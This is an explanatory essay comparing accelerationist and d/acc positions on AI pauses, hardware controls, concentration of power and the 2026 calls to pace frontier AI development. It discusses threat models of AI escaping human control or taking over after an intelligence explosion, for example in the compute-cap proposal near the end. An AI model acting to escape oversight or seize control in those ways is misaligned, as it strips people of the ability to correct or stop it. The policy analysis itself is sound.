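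Even a pause with no exemptions would affect some companies more than others. A start-up with $60 million in the bank and costs of $5 million a month could survive for only a year without income. A company that also sells advertising or office software would still have income. When the pause ended, there would probably be fewer competitors, and the survivors could buy the failed companies cheaply.

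But the large companies would lose the most business during the pause. They sell access to models that run in data centres, and a 99% cut would close nearly all of that market. People could still run smaller open models on their own computers, so for a year or two the most widely available AI would be the decentralised kind that both Buterin and Verdon want. Incumbents have little apparent reason to lobby for this, and large AI companies have shown no sign of doing so. They have more reason to support licences or audits, which add costs without stopping sales.

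Buterin's trusted chip could favour large chip companies. Every industrial AI machine would need one, and designing and certifying it would cost a new manufacturer about as much as it would cost Nvidia. This could affect Verdon's company, Extropic, if the scheme covered its unusual hardware. An international body could reduce the problem by publishing a free design that any manufacturer could copy.

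### What is Buterin's answer?

Buterin denies that power would stay dispersed if governments did nothing. In his essay "Balance of Power", he argues that economies of scale have become stronger than the forces that used to hold large organisations back, and that governments, corporations and populist movements are all becoming too powerful, according to Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*. If he is right, accelerationists are wrong to compare his rules with a world where power stays dispersed. A rule that slightly favours large companies could still leave power more evenly spread than an unrestrained race in which one company wins.

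Andreessen expects competition and the pursuit of profit to spread AI to everyone instead of leaving it in a few hands. His essay for a16z argues that the owner of a new technology makes the most money by selling it to the largest possible market, which is all eight billion people. Cars, radios and mobile phones all started out expensive and then spread. He gives the example of Tesla, which sold a costly sports car to pay for cheaper models.

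This is a good argument about access but a weaker one about control. A person who bought a radio could keep using it whatever the manufacturer wanted, while a company that sells AI over the internet can change the service or cut a customer off. A company might also earn more by keeping its best system for itself. If an AI can design better AI, or trade profitably in financial markets, its owner may not want to rent it to competitors. Andreessen's plan to let open-source AI spread freely would help, but only if open models stayed nearly as capable as the best private ones.

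Buterin also thinks that a race can concentrate power through fear. When attack is easier than defence, he expects either a catastrophe or a protector who offers safety and then stays in charge permanently. People threatened by AI-designed diseases might accept extensive surveillance. Accelerationists who worry about world government therefore have a strong reason to support defensive technology, whatever they think of the pause.

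He also distrusts central authorities on safety, arguing that "the center is often itself the source of risk". In his example, Covid, major governments had funded research that made viruses more dangerous, which he thinks may have caused the pandemic. The World Health Organization then took years to acknowledge that the disease spreads through the air. The origin of Covid remains disputed, but the slow response to airborne spread is enough to show that an authority can be wrong about the danger it is supposed to manage.

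His soft pause depends on three such authorities, all of them international bodies. In the same essay, he observes that the world is becoming less cooperative and that powerful actors now pursue their own interests more openly, which makes these bodies less likely to be independent of the most powerful countries. He does not say who would appoint their leaders or how anyone could remove them. Until he does, an accelerationist can accept everything he says about concentrated power and still oppose giving these bodies control.

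Buterin's proposals against corporate power are more radical than anything in the state laws. He wants to "mandate more diffusion", which means making companies share technology they would prefer to keep. Cryptonewz reports that he also favours adversarial interoperability, in which people build tools that connect to a platform without its owner's permission. Examples include ad blockers and Sci-Hub, a website that gives away research papers without the publishers' permission. Large companies would hate most of this, so it is difficult to portray him as their useful Baptist.

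But a government would have to enforce any mandate to share technology, and it could choose which companies to target. Diffusion also undermines the pause, because the faster powerful AI spreads to small developers and ordinary computers, the less a cut in industrial computing power can achieve. Buterin could resolve this by spreading defensive tools and moderately capable models now and holding back only systems close to superintelligence. He would then have to define which systems are too close, and large companies would certainly lobby over the definition.

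Buterin would also fund defensive technology with money from outside the market, which insiders can capture too. He accepts that people who hand out funds for the public good tend to favour projects that sound worthy and well-connected applicants. He proposes a method called deep funding, in which each juror answers a small random sample of questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Anyone may then submit an AI model that answers all the remaining questions, and the method gives the most weight to a combination of models that agrees with the jurors. Random assignment makes the jurors harder to lobby, and competition between models limits the influence of any one company's AI. Deep funding is still an experiment, and it is far easier to try on software grants than on control of the world's computing power.

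Rob Wiblin introduced his 80,000 Hours interview with Buterin by describing trust in authority as a big and neglected source of disagreement about AI. It explains much of the disagreement over a pause switch. People who expect officials to be honest but slow will see the switch as a safeguard, while people who expect officials to serve themselves will see it as something officials could use against others. Buterin leans further towards the second view than most people who support a pause, so he tries to design a switch that works even if its operators are untrustworthy.

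## Where do the accelerationist camps divide?

Accelerationists, like many people in the AI safety movement, agree that technology has made human life far better and that governments are too quick to obstruct it. Buterin recalled in 2024 that only a few years earlier, effective altruists and the people who became effective accelerationists had been on the same side, against critics they saw as hostile to technology. The two groups split over AI, and accelerationists also disagree about it among themselves.

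Even e/acc was never a single camp. *the slow death of the accelerationist* (2026) describes its followers as a haphazard mix of software founders, far-right attention-seekers and famous venture capitalists, united mainly by rebellion. The post calls the movement "for the most part, dead", but Verdon told Manifold in July 2026 that the movement had won. Both could be true, because a protest movement has less to do once people in power agree with it.

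### Investors, economists and founders

Techno-optimist investors reach most of Verdon's conclusions without relying on his physics. Andreessen once called Verdon's Beff Jezos account a "patron saint of techno-optimism", according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). But Andreessen wants AI to spread because it will help the people who own it, while Verdon wants intelligence to grow whether or not people stay in charge of it.

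Some techno-optimists are closer to Buterin. In *The poverty of anti-tech thought*, published on Noahpinion in August 2026, Noah Smith complained that the political scientist Henry Farrell had portrayed him as a naive optimist. Smith replied that he wants elected governments to deal with several harms from technology, including the catastrophic risks of AI.

The economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado joined Buterin for the panel that closed the d/acc day at Devcon in November 2024. The conference's page for the panel lists the day's themes, including secure cryptography, defence against disease, longevity and decentralised AI. An economist who mainly wants faster growth could support nearly all of these without having any opinion about superintelligence.

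Hanson thinks AI is very unlikely to kill everyone, but he worries about who will influence it. *AI #191*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, quotes his response to a proposal to replace juries with AI, in which he warned that powerful parties would press the companies that make such systems to slant them. That danger exists whether the party is a government or a rich litigant.

Entrepreneur First's "def/acc" programme turned Buterin's idea into an investment strategy. Matt Clifford, who co-founded the firm and co-led the first AI Safety Summit in Britain in 2023, called defensive acceleration "one of the most important ideas in the world today", according to 80,000 Hours. Founders were paid for 12 weeks, then got another 12 weeks of help to prepare for their first big round of investment.

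Buterin gives the "d" in "d/acc" several meanings, and the name "def/acc" keeps only "defensive". A company that sold a government a better way to detect sick travellers at airports would count as defensive even if the government also used it to track people, but Buterin would want to know who controlled the data.

The programme is also a small test of whether markets can provide defence. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that some of the best protections against pandemics were not happening, even though they would require no authoritarianism and perhaps $5 billion of public money at most. If start-ups can sell those protections at a profit, that would support Verdon's faith in founders. Clean air will be a hard test because much of the benefit goes to people the customer would otherwise have infected later, who don't pay for the filter.

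The table sets out what each camp has said. An empty cell means that no clear statement is on record.

| Camp | Can people steer progress? | Is AI exceptional? | Is the state or the monopolist the greater danger? | Must humans stay in charge? | Is any pause acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdon's e/acc | Yes, through founders, investors and culture | Yes, because it can improve itself and its makers | Both, since either could run a single dominant AI | No, and humans who don't change will die out | Not for AI, because countries would cheat |
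| Andreessen | Markets do it best | No, it is code that people own | Both, when they form a protected cartel | They will, because they own the machines | No, because delay costs lives |
| Hanson | | Only slightly, though runaway AI needs its own liability rule | Any powerful party that can press AI companies | | |
| Smith | Yes, through elected governments | It carries catastrophic risks | | | |
| Buterin's d/acc | Yes, by intention and if necessary by law | Yes | Both | Yes, using AI as a tool and later merging with it | Yes, as a last resort |
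| Def/acc | Yes, by funding defensive companies | | | | |

Most of the camps think people can steer progress and differ mainly over how. Buterin still treats steering as the heart of his disagreement with e/acc. In February 2026 he wrote that his view of AGI was about "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration of the arrow" (quoted in Neil 2026, *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure*). Verdon would presumably say that his acceleration isn't undifferentiated either, since he wants to speed up one kind of hardware.

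### Anarchy or totalitarianism?

Rob Wiblin suggested to Buterin that a more basic disagreement about authority underlies the public argument about rogue AI. On this account, people who fear anarchy more than totalitarianism will accept central control of AI as the lesser evil, while those who fear totalitarianism more will hate any policy that depends on it, however good the technical case. Buterin agreed, saying "Yeah, absolutely."

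Wiblin and Buterin both put the risk of doom at roughly 10%, but Wiblin was somewhat more willing to accept central control. He said he trusted authority because he grew up in Australia, where the government made mistakes but was broadly benevolent, and Buterin replied that he came from "Mother Russia".

Buterin added that this distrust isn't limited to American libertarians, because governments also distrust one another. Someone might tolerate a world dictatorship run by their own country but would feel differently if the government in charge were picked at random from the major ones.

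Verdon, Andreessen and Buterin all fear an alliance of big government and big business, but they disagree about a pause because Buterin thinks AI could escape everyone's control, while the other two think this is unlikely or needn't be a disaster. Buterin's distrust of authority explains the form of his pause much better than it explains why he wants one. Somebody who trusted governments more would not have required three separate bodies to authorize the hardware every week.

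His own change of position is further evidence. In 2024 he described the slippery slope as clearly as any accelerationist. He argued that an AI one step short of a deadly superintelligence would be worth trillions of dollars, so only a very powerful global authority could stop people from building it. Once that authority existed, factions would try to seize it, and they might use it to ban other technologies, such as genetic engineering to make people more intelligent, which he supports. Less than a year later he proposed the soft pause because, although he still feared totalitarianism, critics had persuaded him that superintelligence might arrive too soon for his other measures to work.

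Buterin offered another explanation. He thought people who build AI resist believing they are doing harm, and prefer to believe that their own kind of AI is good and other kinds are dangerous. That fits the founding of OpenAI, which presented itself as an alternative to Google. It fits less well with the letter about slowing down that more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed in July 2026.

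### Does e/acc end in a machine god?

Verdon and an OpenAI employee known as roon argued in July 2026 about whether e/acc ends in a "machine god". Verdon's own slogans raise the question. In a post quoted by Reason, he wrote as Beff Jezos, "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us," contrasting himself with people who claim to be building an artificial god in the human image.

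The thermodynamic god seems to be a nickname for the process described in the *Notes*, in which matter arranges itself to capture more energy. In that case it already exists, and no company could own it. Verdon also fears a single dominant AI and wants everyone to have their own machine.

Verdon doesn't want a machine god, but e/acc leaves room for one. Under his measure of progress, power multiplied by intelligence per watt, one enormous AI would score the same as a billion personal ones that used the same total power equally efficiently. To reject the single AI, he has to rely on his argument that variety helps a civilisation adapt. Even that would not exclude an AI that ran many different versions of itself and kept whatever worked.

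Buterin told 80,000 Hours about Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which imagines an economy made up mostly of uploaded human minds. The minds that copy themselves most eagerly take over the population, until nobody has any time or money to spare. Buterin worries that such competition would favour less and less conscious minds, whereas the *Notes* predict that conscious machines will outcompete the others. There is no evidence yet for either prediction, so there is little basis for welcoming the competition.

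Not everyone on the safety side insists on human control. Wiblin said he might enjoy a world in which wiser machines looked after everybody, much as he had enjoyed his childhood. Buterin answered that many people would rather live a harsh life as a lion than a peaceful one as a sheep, and that people who make tens of millions of dollars often keep working. Wiblin suspected that such people are more visible, and that plenty of others would be happy with a quiet life.

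Buterin has continued to make this point to technology investors. A16z's summary of a May 2026 episode, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), mentions "sanctuary technology", which provides safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom. The episode also covers the risk of relying too heavily on automated systems. By November the safety movement was arguing about the same problem under the name "Handoverism". In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that many critics accused Anthropic of planning to hand power over to AI, and that Amodei replied at length. Mowshowitz himself thought the company had no plan at all.

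### How did they react to the calls to slow down?

The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July 2026, signed by 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence (Willison, 2026). Accelerationists could hardly dismiss them as outsiders who didn't understand the technology.

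Willison also describes an earlier letter defending open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign the letter. The company said it had never advocated banning such models, but Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's model.

An accelerationist should judge pacing and a crackdown on distillation very differently. If only the leading companies slow down, the gap between them and the rest shrinks, and Verdon considers a large gap the greatest danger. Distillation is one of the cheapest ways to catch up, so stopping it would protect the leaders. Combining the two proposals could keep the same companies in front for longer.

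Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination with China. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported a slower pace, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft took a position fairly close to d/acc, backing the evaluators but saying that the benefits of AI should spread faster and that a handful of entities must not control it.

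Amodei also asked for exemptions from antitrust law so that companies could coordinate. Andreessen had warned in 2023 about a government-protected cartel of AI companies, and a government-approved agreement among the leading companies to limit their own progress looks a lot like that. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law. They can admit evaluators without either, but an agreement about how fast to release products is much riskier under antitrust law.

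Among the investors, David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. His reply led to a discussion in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* of whether product liability could work instead, and how much an 18-month pause would set back cancer cures. Support for liability from the investors would be surprising, since in 2024 a partner at a16z wanted model makers to face none at all.

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, said the aim was to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Buterin had described this distrust between governments two years earlier, and it would also make his soft pause harder to negotiate.

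Not every accelerationist objected. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, condensed the argument into a slogan: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The idea is plausible for a company whose next accident could bring lawsuits or a ban, but slowing down doesn't help if a rival can go fast without having an accident.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, raised a practical objection on ChinaTalk. He argued that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred pacing to a pause. OpenAI later suggested using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. In November it published how its models' perplexity had improved during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and proposed that other companies do the same. But a company could hold that figure steady and still make its agents much more capable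 in later stages of training.

A few days before 8 November, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, 28 of which proposed limits on building. Frances (2026) reports in *Crypto Bubble Check* that on 8 November Buterin disagreed with the "strong emotional reaction" against the campaigners and wrote that "a slowdown in compute hyper-scaling seems quite net good". This went further than his position eleven months earlier, when he declined to support a moratorium.

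He gave three reasons, and said that none of them was a "doomer" argument:

- Better algorithms would let today's data centres do in four years, and probably sooner, what bigger ones could do in two.
- People need the time to protect themselves against cyberattacks and biological threats.
- Many things besides AI hold science back, so a year's delay to AI would delay science by much less than a year.

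The first claim is reasonable. If algorithms improve threefold each year and hardware would otherwise double each year, developers with no new hardware would need 3.3 years to make two years of normal progress. But this weakens his second reason, because a halt that delays developers by only 1.3 years gives defenders only 1.3 extra years.

Buterin's third reason matters a great deal to the argument about lives lost. If AI would end all deaths, a year's delay would have to cut extinction risk by 0.75 percentage points to be justified if the cures also arrive a year late, but by only about 0.19 points if they arrive three months late. But he gave no evidence for his estimate, and a very capable AI might also remove some of the other obstacles.

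Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. He still opposed a pause, but Lifland quotes him as adding that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. By then the head of a leading AI company and the inventor of d/acc agreed that AI development should slow down, and disagreed mainly about how to slow it and when to stop.

### Does d/acc restrain AI too little?

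Critics in the AI safety movement think Buterin's policy is too weak. Some of them doubted from the start that AI would favour the values he wants to protect. Training an AI to persuade people is fairly simple, because the trainer can check whether they changed their minds. Training one to protect people from bad arguments is harder, because somebody must first decide which arguments are bad. AI could also undermine decentralisation, because large organisations waste effort getting their members to cooperate, and copies of a single AI could avoid most of that waste.

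Buterin's plan to give everyone a personal AI adviser partly answers the worry about persuasion. It does much less to offset the advantages of size. If one AI can run a huge company more cheaply than many people can run small ones, the small ones will struggle even when nobody attacks them.

Another critic objected that new technology can repair the damage done by older technology only if people survive that damage. People had decades to respond to smog and the ozone hole, the critic argued, but they might not have that long with a hostile superintelligence.

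Wiblin doubted that people could keep up with AI by merging with machines. He compared it to building an aircraft around a live bird, which would slow the aircraft down. He argued that any competition strong enough to force people to adopt AI would also force them to drop the human part. Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify, whereas intelligence depends heavily on social skills that humans evolved over a long time. He added that developers already build AI around humans by training it on what people have written and filmed.

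That second point shows that AI learned from humans, but not that it will keep needing them. If Wiblin is right, merging can work only if governments restrict AI that has no human part. Buterin's hopeful ending would then require more restraint than he has proposed.

Both sides also worry about misuse of the label. Wiblin suggested that opponents of progress could invoke d/acc to stop any project by saying something more defensive should come first. Buterin thought this was fair, and said safety advocates could equally complain about accelerationists who call whatever they are building defensive. He had seen this at Ethereum, where people responded to his blog posts by redescribing their existing work as part of his vision. Both complaints could be valid, since d/acc could delay useful products and still let a dangerous one through.

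*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) offers the most specific alternative from the safety side. It proposes having AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, with an independent auditor to check, and then limiting the share used to make AI more capable. In its example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. An accelerationist who cares about the benefits of AI should prefer this to Buterin's switch, which would also turn off the machines that serve customers.

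Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use the year to agree on something more durable. By their standard, and by Lifland's, Buterin's soft pause of one or two years is far too short, unless the defences people build in that time work against a superintelligence.
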